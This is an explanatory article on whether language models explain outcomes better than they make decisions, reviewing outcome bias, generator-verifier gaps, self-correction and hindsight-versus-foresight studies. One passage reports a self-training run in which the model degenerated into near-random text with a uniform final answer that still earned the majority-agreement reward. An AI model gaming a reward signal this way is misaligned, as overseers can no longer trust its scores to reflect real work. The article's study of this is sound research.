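# When AI models explain outcomes better than they make decisions

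## What the claim is and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next, and it answers questions by making such predictions repeatedly. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to explain past events and, increasingly, to decide what to do next. A model that explains outcomes well may still make poor decisions. For example, it may convincingly explain why a plan failed even though it chose that plan itself.

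In an invented example, a company has to move its customer records to a new database and asks a model to choose between two plans. One plan moves everything in a single weekend. The other moves a tenth of the records first and keeps the old system running meanwhile. The model picks the weekend plan, the move fails, and the company loses two days of orders. The same model then reads the logs and writes a sound post-mortem, making three points it could have raised before the move: nobody had rehearsed the move, there was no way to reverse it, and a trial with a tenth of the records would have exposed the fault cheaply.

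Something close to this happened in a real shop. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. This is only an anecdote, and the cause of the reversal is hard to determine. The model may have lost track of its plan, or it may have given in to the next customer who asked; Anthropic later recalled that employees had goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

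In the shop, Claude worked as an agent, meaning that software turned its text into actions and fed the results back to it over many steps. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers train much of this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes attempts like those more likely. If the score depends on outcomes, it will sometimes reward attempts that succeeded by luck.

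### Decision quality and outcome

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time. A bet that returns 3 on a stake of 1 with probability 0.4, and nothing otherwise, has an expected return of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and so an expected profit of 0.2. Someone who can afford to lose the stake should take it, although it loses 60% of the time. A second bet returns 1.2 on the same stake with probability 0.8, and nothing otherwise, so it loses 0.04 on average. A grader who watches each bet once and counts only wins will favour the second, worse bet in 48% of cases and the first in 8%.

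Repeating the bet reduces this problem, but slowly. The profit on the good bet has a standard deviation of about 1.47, so it takes about 216 independent bets for the expected average profit to be twice its standard error. A month of running a shop is a single sequence of linked choices, so the final balance is weak evidence about any one of them.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, "A decision is therefore a bet", and show that people still let outcomes affect their judgments of decisions. They asked twenty students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 could have a bypass operation that would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, with an 8% risk of dying in surgery. The students rated the physician's decision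 to operate at 0.85 when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died, though they knew the odds as well as the physician did. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the different versions to different people, 692 in all, and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

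It is sometimes right to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can treat a disaster as initial evidence of a bad decision. Their experiment removes this reason by giving the judge all the relevant facts. A test of a language model needs to do the same, and it needs to score the choice without using the result.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from decision theory for choices between acting and holding back. Let *p* be the probability that an event will happen, *a* the cost of acting needlessly and *b* the cost of failing to act when the event does happen. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and holding back an expected cost of *pb*, so acting is the better choice once *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). In one of the paper's cases, supporting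 a student who doesn't need it costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. A tutor who sees a 20% risk of dropout should offer support, even though the student would probably stay without it.

Yamin and colleagues gave six small models problems of this kind. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Changing the stakes also changed the stated probabilities, which should have depended only on the evidence. Part of the failure comes from the prompting method, since three of the six models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8% of decisions when they used a chain of thought. The study measures whether a model's decisions are consistent with its stated beliefs, so a model could be perfectly consistent and still decide badly because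 its beliefs are wrong.

### Why an outcome makes explaining easier

Knowing how things turned out can bias a judge, but it is also valid information. Suppose a machine has stopped and there are four equally likely causes, one of which is a faulty motor. A burnt smell occurs with probability 0.9 if the motor is at fault and 0.1 under each of the other causes. Before anyone checks for the smell, the best possible guess is right 25% of the time. The motor is at fault and the smell is present in 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of cases, and the smell is present under some other cause in 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 of cases. Once a mechanic notices the smell, the probability of a faulty motor is 0.225/(0.225 + 0.075), or 75%.

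A flawless reasoner thus gains 50 percentage points from a single observation. A model that moved from 25% to 75% on such cases would have matched the ideal both times, and its advantage in hindsight would reflect extra information rather than greater skill. This is the main difficulty with comparing a hindsight condition, in which the model receives the completed case, with a foresight condition, in which it does not. The raw difference in accuracy proves little, and the useful measure is how far the model falls short, in each condition, of the best score that the available information allows.

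Someone who acts in advance also has to decide what to check. Checking for the smell raises the best attainable accuracy from 25% to 45%, averaged over cases with and without the smell, while an uninformative check leaves it at 25%. In a finished case file, somebody has already chosen what to check, and a model reading the file keeps that advantage even when the final answer is hidden. In the medical cases in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), the model in the hindsight condition does not receive the diagnosis but still knows which findings turned up.

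### Single and double dissociation

If a model still explains better than it decides when a study gives it the same information for both tasks, the result is a dissociation, meaning that the two abilities vary separately. Research on brain injury offers the most careful account of what dissociations can prove. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients with memory impairments. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits. HM alone shows a single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is spared. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material at a normal rate. Together, the two patients show a double dissociation, because each kept the ability that the other lost.

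A single dissociation often occurs simply because one task is harder than the other. Davies borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words. Similarly, a model that explains well but decides poorly may have one general ability that is sufficient for explaining but not for deciding.

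Crossed scores, where each model does better than the other on one task, are stronger evidence that the tasks depend on different abilities. Suppose model A scores 90% on explanations and 60% on decisions, while model B scores 70% and 40%. A single ability could explain why A is better at both. If B instead scored 70% on explanations and 75% on decisions, no single ability could explain the pattern, provided that more of the ability never lowers a score. Even this pattern wouldn't prove that the two tasks use separate machinery. As Davies points out, both tasks might use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees. Concluding that the machinery is separate is an inference to the best available explanation, and a better one may be found.

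Research on language models is not always this cautious. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes two models that made mistakes comparing decimal numbers but described the method flawlessly. The paper calls this a systematic dissociation and attributes it to separate pathways for explaining and executing. But this is a single dissociation. Instructions for comparing decimals are common in school texts, so reciting them may simply be easier than applying them. Showing that the pathways are separate would require further evidence, for instance from the models' internal states.

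A model can also score low because of how it is tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. Some models cannot answer in the format a test requires but still assign the higher probability to the right answer. If researchers collect explanations as free text and decisions in a rigid format, any gap between the two may come from the difference in format.

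### Two precedents in people

People show the same separation, and researchers were arguing about how to interpret it decades before language models existed. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control small simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. Practice improved their control but not their answers, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Here training, rather than brain injury, produced the crossed pattern. The separation was incomplete, because instruction did improve control when people also had to talk while they worked.

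One of these systems was a sugar factory. Its output, in thousands of tons, is twice the number of workers, in hundreds, minus the previous output, plus some random noise, and is kept between 1 and 12. Ignoring the noise, 800 workers produce 11,000 tons after an output of 5,000, and if the manager keeps the same 800, the next output is 5,000 again. People can learn to hold the factory near a target of 9,000 tons without being able to state this rule.

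Berry and Broadbent also found that the better controllers tended to give worse answers, and other researchers took this as a sign of two competing ways of learning. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered a simpler explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. Good controllers stay near the target, so they see less of how the factory behaves elsewhere, but the questionnaire covers the whole range. Among 38 students, those who had seen more kinds of change in output spent less time on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). A second experiment supported this explanation less well, because a group with changing targets saw more of the factory's behaviour than a group with a fixed target but answered fewer questions correctly. Differences in what people saw therefore explain part of the pattern, and the separate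 effects of practice and instruction remain.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) studied people's accounts of their own choices. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly. They also found in several experiments that people who had only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences that the participants reported. They argue that the participants were drawing on general ideas about what usually causes what. Such a report will be accurate whenever the real cause is a plausible one.

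### Four abilities and how to test them

The stockings and the sugar factory concern different abilities, and the database case involves others. The post-mortem shows that the model can explain an outcome. If a colleague had handed it the weekend plan on Friday, noticing that the plan had no way to undo the move would have required checking a proposed answer. The difference between accuracy at checking answers and accuracy at producing them is called the generator-verifier gap. The model might also have written that a staged move was safer and then booked the weekend, which would be a knowing-doing gap. And if someone asks why it chose the weekend, it may reply that speed mattered most when it had taken whichever plan came first on the list. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what actually produced the choice.

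| Ability | Comparison that tests it | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an outcome | The same cases with and without the result, each against the best score that the information allows | The completed case contains more information |
| Checking a proposed answer | Accuracy at judging candidates against accuracy at producing answers to the same problems | Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no verdicts right and almost no open problems |
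| Stating the right option before acting | The stated belief or option against the action, with facts and stakes unchanged | The question and the action differ in wording, length or format |
| Reporting one's own reasons truthfully | The stated reason against the effect of changing the suspected cause, such as the order of the plans | A plausible guess can coincide with the real cause |

Success in one row does not imply success in another. A model could be an excellent checker but give false reports of its own reasons, or act exactly as its stated beliefs imply but explain outcomes poorly.

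Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, draws related distinctions for studies that use models to account for human choices. Decision prediction means getting the choice right, and accuracy on new cases is evidence for it. Rationale generation means producing a coherent and plausible account, and the judgment of readers or experts is enough evidence for it. Decision explanation is the stronger claim that the account reflects what generated or shaped the decision. Wang argues that published studies mostly support prediction and rationale generation, and that researchers too readily treat this support as evidence of explanation.

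The main difficulty is that a system could predict a person's choice from correlations, and a second system could write a persuasive explanation of it, without either identifying why the person chose. Wang therefore asks researchers to state what the explanation is supposed to track, name the weaker systems that could do as well, find evidence that distinguishes the model from those systems, and claim no more than the tested setting supports. If a model attributes people's gambles to a special dislike of losses, a suitable test would present the same gambles with a different reference point, or use pairs of gambles on which dislike of losses and dislike of risk lead to different choices.

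Wang also suggests changing the outcome, which suits post-mortems well. An evaluator could give the model the database file with a note that the weekend move succeeded. If the model now praises the plan's speed as fluently as it had condemned the lack of rehearsal, its account depends more on the result than on the merits of the decision. Some change is reasonable, since a success is mild evidence that the plan was sound, but the lack of a way to reverse the move should count against the plan in both versions.

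Among the objections Wang considers is that an explanation has done its job if it helps its reader. Wang accepts this for explanations written for users, but replies that helping a reader is different from identifying causes. Another objection is that people's accounts of themselves are also unreliable, as the stockings example suggests. Wang responds that this is a reason to be cautious about both, because psychologists already treat what people say about their own minds as data that needs checking. Wang's argument is about standards and includes no new experiment. Wang also sets no numerical threshold, because the right measure depends on what the explanation is supposed to track, so researchers who accept the standard can still disagree about whether a particular study meets it.

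## Checking an answer compared with producing one

The company that moved its database could have used its model either to write a plan or to judge one somebody had already written. If judging is easier, the company could have the model write several plans, judge them all and keep the best. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on mathematics, code and factual questions, because these have reference answers that show which candidates are right.

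### Measuring the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generator-verifier gap as the accuracy a model gains by checking its own answers. The model answers each question many times and then scores its answers. If *A* is the share of all its answers that are correct, and *A*′ is the share among the answers that pass its own check, the gap is *A*′ − *A*. A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so the paper also uses a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, 1 − *A*.

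Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and someone samples five answers to each question. All five are wrong with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one is right in 83% of cases. A perfect checker would pick a right answer in all of those cases, raising accuracy by 53 percentage points.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of all answers are right and accepted, while 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% are wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 27/62, or about 44%, which is only 14 points higher than without the checker. Sampling fifty answers instead of five would hardly help, because a checker that gives only a yes or a no cannot rank the answers it accepts. Accepting wrong answers lowers accuracy much more here than rejecting right ones. If the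 checker accepted every right answer, the figure would rise only to 46%, but if it accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 50%, the figure would rise to 79%.

The 83% also depends on the model having a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, choosing among five samples with a perfect checker still gives 30% accuracy, the same as taking one sample.

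Many studies instead compare the accuracy of a model's verdicts with the accuracy of its answers. This gap is harder to interpret, because its size and even its sign can depend on how verdicts are scored. The imperfect checker above gives the right verdict 62% of the time, which seems 32 points better than the model's 30% accuracy at answering. But a checker that rejected every answer would be right 70% of the time and would be useless for choosing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score from always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is higher. On that measure the checker scores −8 points, even though using it raises the model's accuracy from 30% to 44%.

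### Why checking can be easier

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between checking an answer and producing one. A model has a factual gap if it can confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. They suggest this is partly because confirming an answer only requires choosing between two words, while naming the capital requires generating it piece by piece from the model's whole vocabulary. Aesthetic gaps concern quality that people can recognise but not produce, such as the quality most readers see in Shakespeare. These gaps are the hardest to study because there is no agreed measure of such quality.

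Computational gaps between checking an answer and producing one have the clearest theory. For example, a map might show 20 towns with roads between some of them, and the task is to find a round trip that visits every town once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking a proposed trip requires only confirming that it includes every town and that its 20 roads exist. Finding one by trying every possible order could mean checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one whose running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than a power of the number of towns. Such a method exists if P = NP, which is an open question in computer science.

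*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning. Writing a solution requires finding a path of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from the last. This is an intuition about the task, and a given model may still be unable to check the steps.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can learn to check answers without first learning to produce them. The theorem concerns reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or filter their answers. An implicit reward model takes its scores from an ordinary language model. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the score is β ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)), where π is the probability that the trained model writes *y*,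 π₀ is the probability before this training, and β is a positive constant. An answer therefore scores well if training has made it more likely, even if it is still unlikely.

By the theorem, such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, even if training has multiplied its chance of writing a right answer by at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that limit is e, or about 2.7. A model that originally wrote a right answer once in a billion attempts could then perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones and still write a right answer fewer than three times in a billion.

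The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce one. Razin and colleagues therefore trained a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on pairs of proposed round trips, one valid and one invalid. On new graphs, it scored the valid trip higher in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they asked it to produce round trips, none were valid, even for the graphs it had trained on. The model was given the same graph for both tasks, so this is a clear example of a single dissociation.

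A checker can only help a model find answers it could already give. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* starts from the premise that a model cannot create new information by judging its own output. On this account, training a model on the answers it approves of "sharpens" it, making it more likely to give good answers that it previously gave only occasionally.

### What the measurements show

*Mind the Gap* was the first systematic measurement of the gap between checking answers and producing them. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Small models gained nothing from checking their own work, and on trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point. The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. When models were repeatedly trained on their own filtered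 answers, the gains faded after two or three rounds.

Only the largest models improved on Sudoku, which is surprising because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. A small model may be unable to check answers reliably even when checking is easy.

To control what models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and put each into ten differently worded sentences. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences and tested them during training. Some questions asked for the cure, and others asked whether a named substance was the cure. None of the training sentences were questions, so the models could not have learned the test format from them.

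In every model, verification improved before generation. For a period, a model could judge the invented facts well above chance but state almost none of them. This gap closed with more training in most models, though it never closed in one of the smallest. The researchers then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

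Next the researchers took models that had learned a fact, replaced the answer in all ten sentences and trained the models on the new version. The models switched to stating the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked to judge each answer on its own, they accepted both. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now false, and in ordinary text a new fact seldom comes with an explicit retraction of the old one.

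Commercial models showed similar patterns on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model will accept only the right score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

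Accuracy on the verdicts averages 84% (the mean of 80% and 88%), 34 points higher than the 50% accuracy on the answers. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which would get half of the verdicts right but almost none of the answers. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy, the verdicts reach 68% and the answers about 50%, which cuts the gap roughly in half, to about 18 points. More reasoning before answering made little difference to accuracy on either task.

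These gaps are much larger than the one Song and colleagues found on trivia. One likely reason is that Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the models had not produced, while in *Mind the Gap* each model checked its own. A model that has wrongly learned that a game ended 98–91 will give that score and then approve it. How well a model recognises false statements in general is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch its own mistakes.

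In mathematics, the gains from selection are larger. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five small models from the Phi and Llama families in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Each model wrote several solutions to a problem and scored them. The procedure dropped the low-scoring solutions and, from the rest, chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. For every model and both sets of problems, the chosen solution was right more often than a single attempt. This was true whether there were 2 candidates or 64, with little improvement beyond 16. Because the procedure also uses the model's probabilities, the gain does not come from judging alone.

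Sun and colleagues then repeatedly trained four of the models on their own chosen solutions. Phi-4-mini went from solving 30% of the competition problems it trained on to 45%. They describe the process with a simple rule, in which the gap between chosen solutions and single attempts drives further improvement. Single attempts improve faster, so the gap narrows and progress slows. After *t* rounds the gap is approximately *G* + *c*e^(−*rt*), where *G* is the gap that never closes, *c* is the part that does and *r* is how fast it closes. The curve fits the runs they report well, but they assumed the rule and did not derive it from how the models work. The curve also describes the models' uncertainty about their solutions, which usually, but not always, fell as accuracy rose. Two of the Phi models eventually became more certain and less accurate when they trained on competition problems. In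 one Llama model, the chosen solutions ended up worse than single attempts.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and training rewarded every solution whose answer matched the most common one. Training used no true answers, but at first the model improved about as fast as one trained on them. On the largest set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by much the same final answer to every problem, which still earned the reward because its answers almost always matched. Stopping training early avoids the collapse, but someone needs a few true answers to know when to stop.

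### When checking fails

Two papers from 2023 reported results in the opposite direction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including summaries, dialogue and common-sense questions. Each task had a version that required writing an answer and a version that required choosing one from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. In one summarising task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

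This is compatible with a positive generator-verifier gap, because the comparison is between models and people. A model could choose answers more accurately than it writes them and still choose less accurately than a person who writes answers equally well. The drop to 19% also matters more generally, because any measured accuracy at checking depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are, and a capable model's own mistakes tend to be plausible.

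Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer, review their answer and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

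Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the true answers to decide when to stop. A model that stops as soon as it is right can only gain from further attempts. Under this condition, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which copies of a model debate one another. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the copies solved 83.0% of the school problems, while a majority vote among nine separate responses solved 88.2%. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a study of self-checking should still keep the true answers out of the procedure and give the alternative method as many attempts.

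In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether getting better at solving problems makes a model better at checking solutions, and vice versa. They trained two copies of each of three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one copy for solving the problems and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Every copy then solved new problems and judged solutions written by a different model.

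| Model size (parameters) | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems did not improve judging in the two smaller models, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at judging. Training to judge improved judging in all three models, and the copies trained this way solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve. Their reasoning was also much shorter, about a quarter of the length in the largest model. The claim that practice at solving does not improve judging is weakest for the largest model, whose judging improved almost as much from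 training to solve as from training to judge.

People who practised running the simulated sugar factory also got better at controlling it without getting better at answering questions about it. But training the models to judge solutions improved their solving, which counts against the two abilities being fully separate. A model often has to work through a problem to tell whether a solution is right, so practice at judging may include a good deal of practice at solving.

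Checking loses much of its advantage when it amounts to solving the problem again. One can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but to check whether a scan shows a fracture, one has to look for the fracture again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this loss with medical images in *Verification Mirage*, which tested six small open models that take both images and text. Each model answered questions about the images and then, in a fresh session, judged whether the answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. In the earlier example, where 30% of answers are right, such a checker would raise accuracy to at most 38%, even if it never rejected a right answer.

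The models were also especially lenient towards their own mistakes. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing its mistakes are, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when it had written the answer itself. A model that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

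Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem. When the models answered the question from scratch, without seeing the wrong answer they were supposed to check, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Most of the original errors were stable misreadings of the image, so asking again was a weak test. After five rounds of checking and revising, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers had become right, depending on the set of questions.

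Asking a narrower question worked better. If the model answered "left lung" and a second attempt produced "right lung", the procedure was to ask a fresh session only about the detail that differed, without revealing either answer, and use its observation to choose between them. An early version of this check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, and 12.1% of the right ones. That is a useful gain, though about three quarters of the accepted mistakes remained. The advantage of checking seems to depend on having a test that could contradict the answer and that does not repeat the reasoning behind it.

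### Judging options and thinking of them

Selecting the best of several candidates also requires a good one among them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that can tell whether an option is acceptable but leave out many acceptable options when they have to list them. In their simplest test, they gave a model 15 words and a rule, such as that the word contains a double letter. The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit.

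They scored both versions with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions and equals 1 when there are neither. If ten words fit and a model lists four of them with no mistakes, its score is (2 × 4)/(4 + 10), or 0.57. Across models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, scores rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, but the gap stayed between 0.25 and 0.34. The models could see all 15 words throughout, so they did not have to recall anything. The researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on how much putting a set together lowers the score, because listing also means labelling many words at once and deciding when to stop.

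The models gave these answers without written reasoning. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Models could also write a short program that applied the rule almost perfectly, so they had understood the rule. The problem is therefore easy to fix when there is a compact rule.

To write tests for a program, a model has to work out from a description what every correct program would do. Models that judged programs well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, wrote sets of tests that only 19% to 42% of correct programs passed, often because the tests required behavior the description didn't mention. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap between judging programs and writing tests for one leading model but not for another.

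Reviewing the list afterwards is a weak way to catch missing options. When the researchers planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed a wrong addition six to seven times as often as a missing item. A wrong addition is already on the page, but the reviewer has to think of a missing item to notice its absence. In the database case, a model that would have preferred the staged move if shown both plans may never have listed it, and judging five versions of the weekend plan would not have led the model to consider it.

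### Choices that no test can settle in advance

The company has no reference answer when it chooses a plan, but parts of the choice still resemble the tasks above. Before the weekend, a model could check whether the old system can run alongside the new one, which is a question of fact, and calculate whether all the records can be copied in 48 hours. It could also check whether the plan meets written requirements, such as including a rehearsal and a way to reverse the move.

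Current models do well at checking whether a piece of work meets a particular requirement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which a model had written a research report or carried out a programming task, and people had decided whether the work met a requirement. The records of the programming tasks averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Models were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements and the share of unmet requirements that a model identifies correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the reports, with 94.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on the programming tasks, with 89.4%. Human annotators, scored against the same final labels, got 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the programming tasks.

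The requirements came from people, however, and Peng and colleagues removed any that called for personal preference or for information outside the record. That was the right choice for a benchmark that needs firm labels. But it leaves out which requirements matter, how likely the plan is to fail and how bad failure would be, and decisions often depend on these.

Suppose an unnecessary staged move costs 100 and a failed weekend move costs 1,000, the same stakes as in the student dropout example. Staging is then the better choice when the risk of failure is above about 9%. A model that estimates the risk at 5% will choose the weekend move, and a check of its reasoning will find no error because the choice follows from the estimate. If the real risk is 20%, the weekend move has an expected cost of 200 and the staged move has one of 80. The error is in the 5% estimate, so a checker that uses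 the same estimate will approve the plan every time.

Finding a mistake in an estimate takes evidence that wasn't used to make it, such as the failure rate of similar moves or a trial run on a few records. A second model may help less than expected, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. When Davidson and colleagues asked models from Google and OpenAI about past share prices, both were right more than 90% of the time, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

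Measuring how well a checker judges plans is also hard. In the example with five answers, one would find the 90% and 50% acceptance rates by counting how often the checker accepts answers already known to be right or wrong. Doing the same for plans would require a large set of decisions already sorted into good and bad by some standard other than their outcomes.

After the weekend move has failed, the model can explain the failure partly by checking claims against evidence that nobody had on Friday. It can compare the claim that copying took too long with the times in the log, and the claim that nobody could reverse the move with what the staff tried on Sunday night.

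## The same case with and without hindsight

Medical cases work well for comparing hindsight with foresight. A researcher can reveal or withhold the findings in a case file one at a time and score answers against the final diagnosis.

### One case under three conditions

Ling took 320 written cases and split each into an opening complaint and a list of separate facts, such as a symptom, an examination finding or a test result. In the full-case condition, a model gets everything at once and gives a diagnosis. In the foresight condition, it starts with only the opening complaint and requests one piece of information at a time. For each request, a simple program returns at most one matching fact from the file. A request that matches nothing, or returns a fact the model already has, still uses a turn.

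In the hindsight condition, the model reads all the facts except the correct diagnosis and ranks the six that would help most in diagnosing the case. A fresh session of the model then makes a diagnosis from the opening complaint and the top-ranked facts. In the foresight condition, a fresh session also makes the diagnosis, using the facts the requests produced. The diagnosing step therefore differs between conditions only in the facts it uses.

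The main comparison covers 181 cases that the model had solved when it saw them complete. After three requests in foresight, it was right in 33.1% of them. With the three facts it ranked highest in hindsight, it was right in 73.5%. With a single fact chosen in hindsight, it was right in 55.8%, more than after twelve requests of its own.

In the main results, Ling reports that accuracy after twelve requests was 52.5% in foresight and 77.3% in hindsight. In an appendix, however, Ling states that only 140 of the 181 cases continued beyond six requests, and that accuracy on those was 47.9% and 77.1%. The gap narrowed with more requests on both sets of figures, but it was still 25 to 29 points. Ling also names the model as GPT-5.5 in the main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendices, with GPT-5.5 grading the answers. The appendices are probably right, because they contain the exact settings.

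Ling also ran four models on a shared set of 59 cases, with three requests each:

| Model | Right in foresight | Right in hindsight | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 66.1% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54.2% | 62.7% | 8.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 37.3% | 61.0% | 23.7 |

All four did better in hindsight, though Gemini's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap is half the 40 points in the main comparison, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the cases. In a looser first screen of ten models, which allowed at least six requests, the average gap was 12 points and one model had no gap.

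### What the controls rule out

Because some requests failed or repeated earlier ones, three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. To see whether this shortage explained the gap, Ling cut each hindsight list to the number of facts the model had obtained in foresight on the same case. Hindsight accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% in foresight. Having fewer facts accounts for about 10 points of the 40-point gap. The other 30 depend on which facts the model had and the order in which it saw them. In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact that ranked first in hindsight.

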